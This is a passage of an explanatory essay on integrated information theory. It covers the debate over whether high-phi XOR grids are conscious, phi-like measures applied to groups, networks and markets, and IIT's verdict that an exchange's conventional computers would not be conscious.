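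Phi now grows in proportion to n. Aaronson suggests a list of 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thinks existing computers could handle. Since p has to be larger than n, each number carries more than 46 bits, and phi exceeds 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. If each of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells is either firing or silent, the brain's phi can't exceed 86 billion bits by the same measure, however its cells are connected. The machine's phi would be more than 20,000 times that limit. A finer description of nerve cells would raise the brain's limit, but an engineer could always raise the machine's phi by lengthening the list.

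CD and DVD players use polynomials in the same way, in Reed–Solomon codes, to recover data from scratched discs. Spreading each piece of data over many outputs protects it from local damage and produces high integration as a by-product.

### Why expander graphs matter

One objection is that each output of this machine depends on every input, while a real logic gate has only a few wires. Aaronson answers it with expander graphs, networks that have few connections per point but are still very hard to cut in two.

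An expander network can be drawn as two columns of n points, with three wires running from each point on the left to points on the right. For some fixed number ε above zero, every group of k points on the left must connect to at least (1 + ε)k points on the right, or to all of them if there are fewer than that. If ε is 0.1, any 1,000 points on the left connect to at least 1,100 on the right. In a simple row, where each point connects to itself and its two neighbours, a block of 1,000 adjacent points connects to only 1,002, so the block can be separated from the rest by cutting a few wires at its ends. Separating a large group in an expander requires cutting many more. Random wiring is one way to make an expander, and engineers use similar networks in another family of error-correcting codes.

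Aaronson said he felt safe in asserting that someone could build a physical circuit of this kind with a high phi, but he did not prove it. The claim is plausible, though weaker than his result for the matrix. When a reader objected that a large expander would run out of room for its wires, he replied that brains have the same problem. Much of the brain's interior is white matter, which is essentially cabling between areas of grey matter.

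Aaronson's original machine also runs one way, from inputs to outputs, and then stops. IIT 4.0 assigns a system phi of zero to any such machine, so an ordinary DVD decoder is not a counterexample to the current theory. Aaronson's remedy is to feed the outputs back in repeatedly as the next inputs, which makes the machine recurrent but no more intelligent.

### Tononi accepts the conclusion

Tononi sent Aaronson a fourteen-page reply, which Aaronson published and answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi pointed out that Aaronson hadn't used the latest version of phi, which Oizumi and colleagues had published that same month, but he didn't rest his case on this. He agreed that a large expander would be conscious and added that it needn't even be an expander. A square grid of XOR gates, each wired to its neighbours, would be enough. (An XOR gate turns on when an odd number of its inputs are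 on.)

The phi of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates. A grid of a million gates has 1,000 rows, so cutting it down the middle separates 1,000 pairs of neighbours. With 100 million gates, the cut separates 10,000 pairs. The phi of a single line of gates does not grow this way, because one cut between two neighbours divides the line, however long it is.

Tononi first argued that common sense cannot settle whether a grid is conscious, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He also argued that a theory built on axioms about experience should be tested mainly against established facts about the brain, not intuitions. He said IIT explains why consciousness depends on the cortex and not the cerebellum, and why it fades in dreamless sleep and some seizures. On this view, if the theory does well on those cases, we should take seriously what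 it implies about a grid.

Tononi's last argument starts from the experience of looking at a blank wall. The experience contains a great deal of structure, even though it seems almost empty. Every location is present at once, to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far, and the viewer doesn't have to work any of this out. If IIT is right, something physical must have a matching structure, and Tononi thinks a grid does.

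Barrett and colleagues explain how the grid's cause–effect structure is supposed to match our experience of space. A connected patch of the grid can't be divided without cutting a direct link between neighbours, so it contributes to the structure as a unit. Two patches with a gap between them can be separated without cutting such a link, so they don't contribute jointly. The connected patches overlap and contain one another just as the spots a person can pick out in their visual field do. Much of the back of the cortex has grid-like wiring, and IIT's supporters think these areas give us our experience of space.

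*Of maps and grids*, by Grasso, Haun and Tononi, also claims that a network's wiring matters more than the job it does. The paper compares a grid-like model of cortex with a map-like network that lacks sideways connections. Both can represent where a stimulus is and direct the eyes to it, but the paper argues that only the grid's causal structure accounts for the experience of seeing the stimulus *at a place*.

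Tononi claims that wiring which produces an experience of space inside a head would also do so outside one. This is more careful than arguing that a wall must be conscious because seeing one feels like something. But the cortical grids we know about belong to brains that are conscious anyway. Evidence that these grids shape a person's experience of space is not evidence that one of them would have an experience if it were cut out and kept running alone. Tononi needs IIT to reach that conclusion.

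### A grid in which nothing happens

The grid does not need to be active. If every XOR gate is off, every gate receives only "off" signals and stays off. *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* (Pruss, 2024) describes it as well known that such a frozen grid can still have phi proportional to the square root of its size.

As with the looped alarm, the result depends on what the gates *would* do. If someone switched on one gate in the middle, its four neighbours would turn on at the next step, and the pattern would spread. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five units. With one particular unit on, the network has 23 distinctions and a structure phi of 22.26 ibits. Turning the unit off leaves the number of distinctions unchanged and lowers structure phi somewhat. But if the unit is stuck off, so that nothing could turn it on, it drops out of the complex,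 and the other four units have 14 distinctions and a structure phi of only 3.35 ibits. Albantakis and colleagues accept the implication that a system that never changes may be dynamically "dead" and still have an experience, perhaps of "pure presence".

Barrett and colleagues think critics have made too much of this. They agree that the structure phi of an inactive grid grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but deny that this means a lot of consciousness, because the grid's experience would never change and would contain nothing but empty space, without even a sense of time. They suggest describing consciousness along several dimensions, such as average phi, how much the contents vary over time, and how complex they are. An inactive grid would score highly only on average phi. They conclude that the grid is a problem for phi as a measure of how much consciousness there is, not for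 IIT as a whole.

It does help to ask what "more conscious" would mean. Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* points out that a grid with ten times a person's consciousness surely wouldn't have ten times as many experiences, or hear sounds ten times as loud. But Barrett and colleagues are proposing a change to the theory, since Albantakis and colleagues explicitly identify structure phi with the quantity of consciousness. Even with that change, the theory would keep the stranger half of the claim, that a sheet of switched-off gates has an experience, however dull.

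### Does the result survive in IIT 4.0?

A full IIT 4.0 analysis of a million gates is impossible, but published examples of small networks partly answer the question. *System Integrated Information* analyses several four-unit networks in which every unit is off.

| Wiring of the four units, all off | System phi (ibits) | Share of the system's intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical, with no weak point | 0.34 | 48.1% |
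| Two strong pairs, weakly linked | 0.15 | 21.2% |
| Three units strongly linked, one weakly attached | 0.06 | 10.0% |

So in IIT 4.0 a silent network can still be conscious, and its wiring makes a large difference. The six-unit lattice with a structure phi of 11,452 ibits also shows that a small, simple network can have a very rich structure. But unlike the identical gates in Tononi's grid, the units of that lattice respond to their inputs in different ways. The richness is also fragile, since slightly rewiring the lattice produces the six-unit system in which four of the units have a higher system phi than all six together.

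An XOR gate with one random input behaves like a coin toss, whatever its other inputs are. Suppose an analyst cuts a million-gate XOR grid down the middle and replaces the signals going from left to right with noise. About 1,000 gates along the border then produce random outputs, so the probability of the grid's next state falls from 1 to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a loss of 1,000 ibits. The weakest cut may run elsewhere, but the loss will be of the same order, so on the effect side integrated information still grows with the square root of the number of gates.

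On the cause side, IIT 4.0 gives a low score to a state that could have come about in many ways. In a square grid where each gate reads only its immediate neighbours, the all-off state could have followed another all-off state, or a state in which only the gates on the diagonal from corner to corner were on. In the second case, each gate beside the diagonal reads two gates that are on, and the two signals cancel. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible causes like these. The formula multiplies the loss by the probability of one particular cause, so system phi is practically zero.

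Adding a single column, to make a grid of 1,000 by 1,001 gates, leaves the all-off state with exactly one possible cause and brings system phi back to around 1,000 ibits. It's hard to believe that one extra column could make so much difference to whether a million gates form a single whole. Aaronson's worry about robustness therefore applies to IIT 4.0 as well, although the newer version has a rule for breaking ties between partitions.

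Under the 2025 formula of Mayner and colleagues, a grid of perfectly reliable gates has a system phi of zero, so phi can be above zero only if the gates are somewhat noisy. Too much noise keeps phi low, because the formula also multiplies by the probability that all the gates are right together. If each gate is right 98.2 per cent of the time, like the units in the six-unit ring, 1,000 gates are all right together only about once in 76 million steps. Even with the ideal amount of noise, a system that loses 1,000 bits across its weakest cut can't score more than about 7 ibits, and one that loses a million bits can't exceed about 16.

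This makes it much harder for a grid to reach an enormous *system* phi, but it doesn't rule out a conscious grid. To be a complex, a grid only needs a higher system phi than any system that overlaps it, and its structure phi can be enormous even when its system phi is modest. The same arithmetic is also a problem for the cortex, with its billions of nerve cells. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that nerve cells are nearly deterministic when background conditions are well controlled, but an engineer could make logic gates at least as reliable. A version of IIT that excluded grids because of noise would probably exclude brains too.

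### Aaronson's thermometer

Aaronson wasn't persuaded by the comparison with Copernicus. Suppose someone builds a thermometer based on a new definition of temperature and finds that boiling water is colder than ice. Nobody would call this a discovery, because part of what "hot" means is that boiling water is hot and ice isn't. The thermometer is faulty or is measuring something else. Physicists eventually defined heat in an unfamiliar way, through the motion of molecules, but their definition got the familiar cases right first. A theory of consciousness should likewise get clear cases right, such as awake people and rocks, before anyone relies on it for fetuses, coma patients or machines.

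One of Aaronson's readers, Adam McKenty, found a weakness in this analogy. We can feel heat in all sorts of objects, but each of us observes consciousness directly only in ourselves. People who could feel heat only in an electric kettle might decide that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug or switch. Aaronson agreed and said that the proper counterpart of heat was the set of *observable signs* of consciousness, "whether intelligence or whatever else". This is a substantial concession, because if the clear cases are clear only because of observable signs, a system without those signs is clearly unconscious only if consciousness requires them. The patients with hidden awareness show that consciousness doesn't require visible behaviour.

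Aaronson's second criticism is harder to answer. Tononi counts the cerebellum as a success for IIT, because it has low integration and people can lose it without losing consciousness. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious on its own. If Tononi answers that this is obvious, Aaronson can say it is just as obvious that the grid isn't conscious. Another reader replied that we have evidence that the cerebellum isn't part of the consciousness that *reports*, and that IIT can be tested on where the borders of that consciousness lie. This is a fair defence of the evidence from brains, but it doesn't extend to the grid, which makes no reports to compare with the borders IIT predicts.

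Aaronson also asked why the argument from looking at a wall shouldn't apply to looking at a rope. Looking at a rope is a structured experience too, with points to the left and right of others, yet a line of gates has very little phi. Supporters of IIT have since associated a directed chain of units with the feeling of time passing, according to Barrett and colleagues. But a chain in which influence runs strictly one way has a system phi of zero, so under IIT it isn't conscious by itself and could only contribute to an experience as part of a larger complex.

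### Cerullo's trivial rival

Michael Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, challenges the evidence offered for accepting that the grid is conscious. He invents a rival theory, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, which equates consciousness with the amount of information travelling round a system in loops. Its measure, "Omicron", is the circulation in the whole system minus the circulation left after the least damaging partition. The theory gives the same answers as IIT about the cerebellum, which has few suitable loops. It also implies that cutting the connection between the brain's two halves leaves two conscious systems, since each half keeps its own loops. Cerullo concludes that these cases give IIT no special support.

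His rival theory is less arbitrary than he suggests, because it borrows both the feedback and the partition from IIT. But his point doesn't depend on the theory being arbitrary. If two theories explain the same brain data, we can't use that data to decide which one to apply to a grid. The two theories might well disagree about a silent grid, in which no information is travelling.

Cerullo also rejects the idea that experience consists in ruling out alternatives. In Tononi's example, a person's experience of a dark room differs from a light sensor's response because the person's brain rules out countless other scenes. Cerullo replies that brains distinguish many states because their function is to represent information. That might make integrated information necessary for consciousness, but doesn't make it sufficient.

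Cerullo thinks that Aaronson and Tononi disagree partly because they mean different things by "consciousness". Tononi said that he and many other people find the idea of a conscious grid quite intuitive, and Cerullo sees no way to settle such a disagreement by introspection. He proposes that IIT describes "noncognitive" consciousness, or protoconsciousness, which is experience without memory, attention or a mind to have it, whereas Aaronson means the kind people have when awake. If so, Tononi can call the grid conscious and Aaronson can deny it without contradicting each other. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar complaint after a talk by Tononi: "You have a theory of something, I am just not sure what it is".

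The distinction is useful in medicine. If an unresponsive patient had a high phi, a doctor would want to know whether the patient was in pain or dreaming, and a value that could equally indicate bare protoconsciousness wouldn't help much. But the distinction doesn't resolve the original disagreement. If there is something it is like to be the grid, the grid is phenomenally conscious, with or without a mind. Tononi says there is, and Aaronson thinks there plainly isn't.

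### Refutation, prediction or stalemate?

The grid doesn't refute IIT. Aaronson would need to establish that the grid feels nothing, and his only evidence is that this seems obvious. His confidence may be justified, but Tononi denies that the grid feels nothing, and no measurement of it can show which of them is right.

For the same reason, calling the conscious grid a prediction is too generous. The related predictions that can be tested are about people. For example, Albantakis and colleagues expect that changing the strength of connections in the relevant parts of the cortex would change a person's experience even if nerve activity stayed the same. A positive result would support their account of how people experience space, but it would leave open whether a grid could be conscious without the rest of a conscious brain.

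The dispute over the grid itself is a stalemate, but Aaronson's argument still weakens the case for the theory. He showed that very high integration is easy to produce and can be a by-product of protecting data from scratches. Before his argument, someone might have supposed that only something as remarkable as a brain could have a huge phi, which would have made it more plausible that phi is sufficient for consciousness. Without that reason, the claim of sufficiency rests almost entirely on the argument from the axioms. The sophistication of an exchange doesn't support the claim that it is conscious either. If IIT implies that an exchange is conscious, that is because of how its parts constrain one another, and the same reasoning applies to a large enough sheet of gates that are all switched off.

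## What has been found when phi was measured in groups and networks?

Nobody has calculated IIT 4.0's phi for a group of people, a market or a working computer network. But researchers have applied simpler formulas, also called phi, to groups and networks, and closely related formulas to markets. The best-known results come from David Engel and Thomas Malone of MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, who found that groups with higher values tended to perform better. This is useful evidence about teamwork but very weak evidence about consciousness, because the formulas measure patterns in recorded activity rather than causes.

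### Four people and a brick

The first study used data from an earlier experiment in which 68 groups of four people worked on shared online tasks, such as listing uses for a brick, solving puzzles from an intelligence test and copying out long passages of text. Some groups sat together and talked, while members of the others sat apart and could only type messages. Engel and Malone combined each group's scores into a single number, its "collective intelligence", which accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in performance across the tasks.

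To calculate phi, Engel and Malone described the state of each group at each moment. In the groups that talked, each person had a microphone, and software identified who was speaking in each 200-millisecond step. If only the first and third members were speaking, the state was (1, 0, 1, 0). Engel and Malone then used the whole-minus-sum formula, which compares how well the whole group's state predicts its later state with how well two subgroups' states separately predict their own later states. They used a delay of two seconds because average phi was highest at that delay. In the typed groups, each message was one time step, with its author "on" and everyone else "off".

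In the 2017 preprint, Engel and Malone report correlations between phi and collective intelligence of 0.401 for the groups that talked, 0.352 for those that typed and 0.372 for both together. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) The published version gives a combined correlation of 0.370, so phi accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in collective intelligence. Excluding one group that was a borderline outlier lowers the correlation to 0.290 and the share to about 8 per cent.

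The result for the typed groups is hard to interpret. Exactly one member is "on" at each step, so anyone who knows the states of three members can work out the fourth. If we separate one member, Ann, from the other three, those three carry all the information that the whole group carries. The formula subtracts that information and also the information Ann's earlier state provides about her later one, so the result for this division can't be above zero. Since phi comes from the weakest division, no typed group can have a phi above zero if the calculation followed the published description. Four people who type in strict rotation score about −0.12 bits, and four people who roll a die to decide who types next score 0. A "higher" phi in a typed group is therefore only a less negative number, which is weak evidence of integration.

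### Wikipedia editors and internet traffic

The second study covered 999 articles that Wikipedia lists as "vital". Volunteers grade articles as C, B, Good Article, A or Featured Article, from lowest to highest. Engel and Malone defined a group as the people who edited an article in the 30, 60 or 90 days before its grade changed, and treated each edit as one time step.

Groups that produced better articles generally had higher phi, but the relationship was weak. On a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, the preprint reports 0.07 for the 30-day periods and 0.13 for the 90-day periods. Better articles also had more editors, with an average of 26 in the 60 days before an article became Featured, compared with 9 for a C article. When Engel and Malone adjusted for the number of editors and the number of edits per editor, phi still differed by grade overall (p = 0.005) but no longer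 rose steadily with it. A articles scored 1.29 above C articles. Featured articles, the highest grade, scored only 0.37 above C articles, a difference small enough to be chance.

For the third study, Engel and Malone used recordings from a monitor in San Jose on one of the internet's backbone links, the high-capacity lines that carry traffic between regions. They took one minute of traffic roughly every six months from 2008 to 2014. They counted a machine as "on" if it sent any data during a 100-millisecond step. Each minute included hundreds of thousands of machines, far too many for the formula, so they analysed about 100 at a time. They picked most of these samples by following the traffic from one machine to the next, and averaged the results over 100 samples for each date.

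Phi rose over the six years, but the trend depends on a statistical correction for a drop in measured phi between 2011 and 2012, which new recording hardware had caused. When Engel and Malone picked machines at random, phi didn't rise, which they attributed to random samples missing most of the interactions. Oddly, when they analysed only the first 10 million packets of data from each minute, the random samples showed the steepest rise of all, about twice that of the other methods. Machines picked at random from hundreds of thousands rarely communicate with each other, so this rise may reflect some general change in traffic.

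Even a reliable rise in these samples wouldn't give the phi of the internet. If two large networks were joined by a single slow cable, most samples of 100 machines would miss that weak point, because they would come from one side or mix machines that have little to do with the cable.

### Recorded activity is not causal power

In the larger groups, Engel and Malone couldn't test every way of dividing the system in two, so they treated each editor or machine as a separate part. On articles with up to 14 editors, where they could check this shortcut against the full search, it gave higher values but the two correlated well (0.83). The shortcut can still be badly wrong. Balduzzi and Tononi's *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* describes four units that form two unconnected pairs. The whole generates 4 bits and each pair generates 2, so the integrated information is zero. If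 the units in each pair copy each other, a single unit's state gives no information about its own previous state, so the shortcut gives 4 − 0 = 4 bits instead of zero.

The formula also gave no answer or an impossible one in 19.5 per cent of the Wikipedia cases and 67 per cent of the internet cases. Engel and Malone then removed the 5 per cent of nodes whose activity varied least and recalculated, on average slightly more than twice. This is reasonable for studying activity, because a node that is almost always off does little to help predict what the others will do. But under IIT, a silent unit can matter a great deal, as in the grid of switched-off gates.

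Recordings also can't separate influence from a shared cause, which is why IIT requires an analyst to set the system to each possible state. Two servers may become busy together because thousands of people are watching the same football match, even if neither server affects the other. Mediano and colleagues describe the practical measures as measures "not of mechanism, but of dynamics". Their values depend on which earlier states were actually likely, whereas IIT's phi depends on which earlier states *could* have produced the present one.

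The grain of the measurements is also a problem. Describing a person only by whether they are speaking is convenient, but it leaves out nearly everything that happens in their brain. Engel and Malone chose time steps that gave high values of phi, but they didn't search among different kinds of unit.

### Why exact phi is out of reach

The interventions would be manageable for four people, who have only 16 combinations of speaking and silence. The numbers then grow very quickly.

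| Units, each on or off | States to test | Ways to divide into two parts | Ways to divide into any number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 511 | 115,974 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,287 | about 5.2 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 6.3 × 10²⁹ | about 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵ |

A computer that checked a billion divisions a second would need about 20 trillion years to check just the two-part divisions of 100 machines. IIT 4.0 requires a larger search, because it allows more kinds of cut and covers every candidate system. Barrett and Mediano (2019) point out in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that the computing time grows faster than exponentially even at a single grain. Searching over all grains adds to that time.

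Shortcuts exist for some of the simpler measures. Mediano and colleagues describe one by Toker and Sommer that looks for natural clusters in a network and tests only the divisions those clusters suggest, which makes it possible to handle hundreds of nodes. Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues (2019), in *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying*, propose another, which uses the effect of disturbances on the length of the shortest program that could reproduce a system's behaviour. A shortcut is useful only if its answers track the exact ones, and researchers can check that only where they can calculate both. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, checked several shortcuts this way, but they had to use very small models because exact values can't be calculated for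 a system as large as an exchange.

### Does phi have a value at all?

Barrett and Mediano argue that the formula for phi doesn't define a number for most physical systems, a problem that a faster computer wouldn't solve. They were writing about IIT 3.0, and one of their three objections is now much weaker.

That objection concerns the distance between any two states of a system, which IIT 3.0 needed for its way of comparing probability distributions. For on/off units, one can count how many units differ, but for other states there are several reasonable options. If one share price moves by 3 cents and another by 4, the distance between the old state and the new one could be 7 (the sum), 5 (the straight-line distance) or 4 (the larger move), and the axioms don't determine which to use. IIT 4.0 doesn't need such a distance because it compares the probabilities of one particular state instead.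 The broader complaint, that the axioms don't lead to a single formula, is harder to dismiss, since Mayner and colleagues changed the formula again in 2025.

The other two objections still apply, and Barrett and colleagues repeated both in 2026. IIT begins by treating every possible state as equally likely. This is impossible for a quantity with no upper limit, such as a share price, because equal probabilities for infinitely many values can't add up to 1. An analyst could sort prices into a limited number of bands, but would then need a reason for choosing those bands and a proof that phi doesn't grow without limit as the bands get finer.

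The remaining objection, about memory, is that at many grains the next state doesn't depend only on the present one. Barrett and Mediano's example resembles a textbook model of a share price. A number goes up or down by 1 at each step with equal probability, and the analyst records only whether it is above 100. If the number is 101, there is an even chance that it will still be above 100 at the next step. If it is 102 or more, it certainly will be. The record is the same in both cases, so the probability of staying above 100, which IIT requires, lies between one half and 1, depending on a history that the record leaves out.

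Recording the number itself would not solve this, because IIT's search covers every grain and nobody can complete it if even one grain has no defined value. A supporter of IIT could restrict the search to grains where the formula works. That seems sensible, but it would be a new rule, and someone would have to explain why consciousness should depend on it.

This is why Barrett and colleagues regard the practical measures as stand-ins for phi rather than approximations of it. An approximation needs a well-defined target and a known limit on the error, as when engineers use Newton's theory in place of Einstein's to plot a rocket's path. The researchers compare the practical measures to gross domestic product, which people use as a rough guide to living standards although no formula connects the two.

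### Six measures, three rankings

In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) classified possible measures by three choices with 5, 12 and 7 options, which makes 420 combinations. He found that only a handful had desirable properties.

Mediano and colleagues compared six measures on the same simulated eight-node networks. Influence travels in one direction round the one-way ring, while neighbours in the two-way ring influence each other. A search program designed the third network in the table to have high phi.

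| Measure | What it captures | One-way ring | Two-way ring | Designed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | Predictive information lost after a cut | 1st | 5th | 3rd |
| Decoder-based | Accuracy lost when decoding the past as if the parts were separate | 1st | 5th | 3rd |
| Integrated synergy | Predictions that need the parts jointly | 1st | 3rd | 5th |
| Geometric | Distance from the nearest system without the cut connections | 1st | 3rd | 5th |
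| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained after a cut | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between pairs | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |

The ranks are out of six networks. The fully connected network ranks last on every measure, but whether the two-way ring is more integrated than the designed network depends on the measure. Rankings can also change with the strength of the connections. With weaker connections, two networks designed for high phi overtake the one-way ring on the whole-minus-sum measure.

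An even simpler test by Mediano and colleagues is more relevant to markets. They gave two nodes that influence each other increasingly similar random inputs, leaving the connections unchanged. Stochastic interaction grew without limit, the geometric measure stayed the same, three others fell to zero, and whole-minus-sum phi went below zero. Traders who read the same news also receive similar inputs, so a researcher could report that a busy news day makes a market far more integrated, less integrated, or neither, depending on the measure. Engel and Malone used whole-minus-sum phi, whose behaviour Mediano and colleagues call "erratic", with the small groups and a regression-based version of it in the other two studies.

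### Measurements on market data

The most informative market study is by Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*. They took daily closing prices from 2010 to 2026 for 421 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and analysed all 88,410 pairs. For each pair, they split the information that past price changes carry about future ones into 16 components. One component, lasting synergy, is information that can be obtained only from both companies' past changes together and that concerns only the combination of their future changes.

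For example, suppose two on/off units will match at the next step if they match now and differ if they differ now, but everything else is random. Knowing one unit's state doesn't help predict anything about the next step, but knowing both is enough to predict whether the next two states will match, which is one bit of pure synergy.

Liardi and colleagues then drew a network of companies in which pairs with more synergy had stronger links. The links were slightly concentrated within industrial sectors such as energy or health care, scoring 0.026 on a measure of clustering where 0 means no more links within sectors than expected. Randomly rewired networks scored much lower. The total amount of information showed no such clustering. Synergy faded over longer periods.

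So there is structure in price movements that we can't see by studying companies one at a time. But the study covers only pairs, so it doesn't provide a phi for the market. Firms in the same sector also respond to the same outside events, and prices recorded once a day can't capture what an exchange's computers do within a second. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) finds no major conflict between synergy and IIT's axioms and recommends synergy as a basis for measuring integration, but shows that synergy differs from the definitions IIT used between 2008 and 2025.

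Two other studies, neither of which calculated phi, found large changes in related measures around financial crises. Quax, Chliamovitch and colleagues (2017), in *Information processing features can detect behavioral regimes of dynamical systems*, found a sudden, lasting shift in 2008 for currencies and euro interest-rate contracts, and a gradual change for dollar contracts. *Emerging interdependence between stock values during financial crashes* (2016) tracked the flow of information between stocks from 2000 to 2015, and found that it began to rise months before the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. A much simpler explanation for these changes is that frightened investors watch one another more closely, but anyone who treats such measures as signs of consciousness would also have to consider whether markets become more conscious during a panic.

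### How much a high reading proves

In their preprint, Engel and Malone speculated that their results were at least consistent with groups being conscious to some degree, because people generally perform better when they are more conscious and groups with higher phi also performed better. They were clear that this proved nothing, and they left the discussion out of the published version. The comparison adds little support for group consciousness, because we would expect people who respond to one another to do better at shared tasks whether or not the group has any experience of its own. In the preprint, they also questioned the exclusion postulate, which would prevent a group and its members from both being conscious.

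A practical reading can also be too high or too low. As the two-unit examples showed, the whole-minus-sum formula can give a positive score to a one-way system, whose system phi is zero. A recording of the silent grid would contain only zeros, leaving nothing to predict, so the practical formulas would show no integration even where the grid's system phi is high. A practical reading therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for a system's phi.

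A high reading is still a reason to look for causal links. If the price movements of two energy companies together carry information that neither carries alone, a researcher can ask whether trading in one affects trading in the other, or whether both follow the oil price. Trading halts offer a partial test, because they fix the state of one share from outside while the others keep trading. A halt with a cause unrelated to the rest of the market would be closer to the evidence IIT requires than years of passive price data, though it would still test only one of an enormous number of states.

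## Would the computers of a stock exchange be conscious?

According to integrated information theory (IIT), a stock exchange's computers, leaving aside the people who trade on it, would almost certainly not be conscious. Conventional computers pass signals through a few narrow channels, and IIT implies that such hardware divides into many tiny complexes, whatever program it is running. The main evidence is an exact analysis of a computer with 117 parts, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether an exchange's servers resemble that computer.

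### How an order travels

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 300 shares for up to £10.03 each. Its broker sends the order to a gateway, a server that checks who sent it and whether it breaks any limits. The gateway passes the order to a sequencer, which numbers incoming messages to set the sequence in which the exchange handles them. The order then goes to the matching engine, the program that makes the trades. For each company's shares, the engine keeps an order book, which lists unfilled offers to buy and sell, ranked by price and then by time of arrival.

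Say the book contains offers to sell 200 shares at £10.02 and 300 at £10.03. The engine gives the fund the 200 cheaper shares, then 100 at £10.03, leaving 200 on offer at that price. A confirmation goes back through the gateway to the broker, and the market data feed broadcasts the trades and the updated book. Exchanges differ in the details, but on a modern one the whole process often takes well under a thousandth of a second.

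Most of this traffic runs one way, from gateway to feed. The machines send some signals backwards, such as confirmations and requests to resend a lost message. But published prices lead to new orders only through traders and their programs, which are outside the exchange's machinery. Designers also want the matching engine to be perfectly predictable, so that two copies receiving the same numbered messages make the same trades and one can take over if the other fails.

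IIT assesses the integration of the physical circuits that run a program, not of the items in the program. The order book looks integrated because each order affects what later orders can do. If someone else had bought the 200 cheaper shares a moment earlier, the fund would have paid more. But the circuits that run the order book may not constrain one another as thoroughly as the orders do.

### A computer small enough to analyse

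Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, answered this question for a pair of very small systems. The first, the target, has four on/off units called P, Q, R and S. The second is a basic computer that simulates the target. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, a research proposal for a prize, describe how the computer works:

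1. Four units in a data register, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, store the present state of the simulated target.
2. Other registers store the program, a table that gives the target's next state for each present state.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among signals, uses the present state to find the right entry in the table.
4. Buffer units hold the answer until the clock lets the data register change.

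The computer needs eight updates to compute one step of the target. Apart from this delay, the two systems go through the same sequence of states forever. A functionalist who cares only about inputs and outputs would therefore treat them alike, but they differ greatly under IIT.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| System phi of the whole | above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
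| Structure phi | high for its size | 6 or less in each complex |
| Effect of switching to a different target | structure changes substantially | structures stay simple and similar |

The computer has about 29 times as many units as the target but isn't a single system. The result holds across the computer's different states. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) identifies some of the fragments as memory registers and the clock.

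According to Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and Koch originally argued that the computer breaks up because each transistor's behaviour depends on only a tiny subset of the other components. This can't be the whole explanation, because each gate in Tononi's XOR grid also has only a few neighbours, and the grid has a large phi. Marshall and colleagues explain it better. Computers of the usual design have bottlenecks, central pathways that most causal influences have to pass through, and a system with a bottleneck is easy to cut in two.

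A clock alone can give the whole machine an integrated information score of zero. In a simple digital circuit, the clock controls when the other parts update, but they do not affect it, so separating the clock from the rest may lose no information.

An analyst could leave out the clock and look for a large complex among the remaining parts, but small pieces tend to score higher than the larger systems that contain them, as a memory cell illustrates. The cell keeps its bit unless a control line switches on and makes it store a new one. While the line is off, the cell's present state completely determines its next state, so the cell alone has 1 ibit on the effect side under the 2023 formula. Suppose the cell is instead part of a larger system that includes the control line, and a cut replaces everything the cell receives from the rest of that system with noise. Half the time, the noise leaves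 the control line off and the cell keeps its bit. Otherwise, the cell stores a random bit, which has a 1/2 chance of matching the old one. The cell therefore still keeps its state with a probability of 3/4, and the loss from the cut is only log₂ (4/3), or about 0.42 ibits.

This sketch simplifies the full calculation, which also covers causes and corrects for the number of connections in each cut. But engineers design memory cells to hold their contents whatever the neighbouring circuits are doing, and under IIT this independence makes a cell more of a unit by itself than as part of the machine.

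### The matching engine and the payroll

Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate a different target, four units (W, X, Y and Z) that follow Rule 110, in which each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The new target had a very different cause–effect structure from the old one. The computer simulated the new target just as faithfully, but its own cause–effect structures stayed simple and stereotyped.

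A conventional computer stores its program as a pattern of ons and offs in memory, so loading a new program changes the pattern but not the wiring. If an exchange ran its matching engine on a processor during the day and its staff payroll on the same processor at night, IIT would therefore give nearly the same result for both. The results might not be identical, because phi depends on a system's present state as well as its wiring. *Only what exists can cause* claims that the small structures would be the same whatever the computer was simulating, whereas Marshall and colleagues claim only that they remain "qualitatively similar". The weaker claim is enough here, since neither program would turn the fragments into a whole.

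It follows that better software couldn't make the exchange conscious. A matching engine that could also explain its trades in fluent English would be no closer to having an experience if it ran on the same servers. Findlay and colleagues extend the point to a computer that simulates a person's behaviour, and possibly to one that simulates the neurons in a person's brain.

*Only what exists can cause* holds that only a complex exists in its own right, and that a computer as a whole is a useful aggregate of "ontological dust". Since only what exists can cause anything, it concludes that the computer, strictly speaking, causes nothing. The same goes for a rock that rolls down a hill and dents an empty car, which the paper describes as dust causing dust. On this view, if an exchange's computer suspends trading and a fund goes bankrupt as a result, the computer didn't strictly cause the bankruptcy,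 although people may go on saying that it did.

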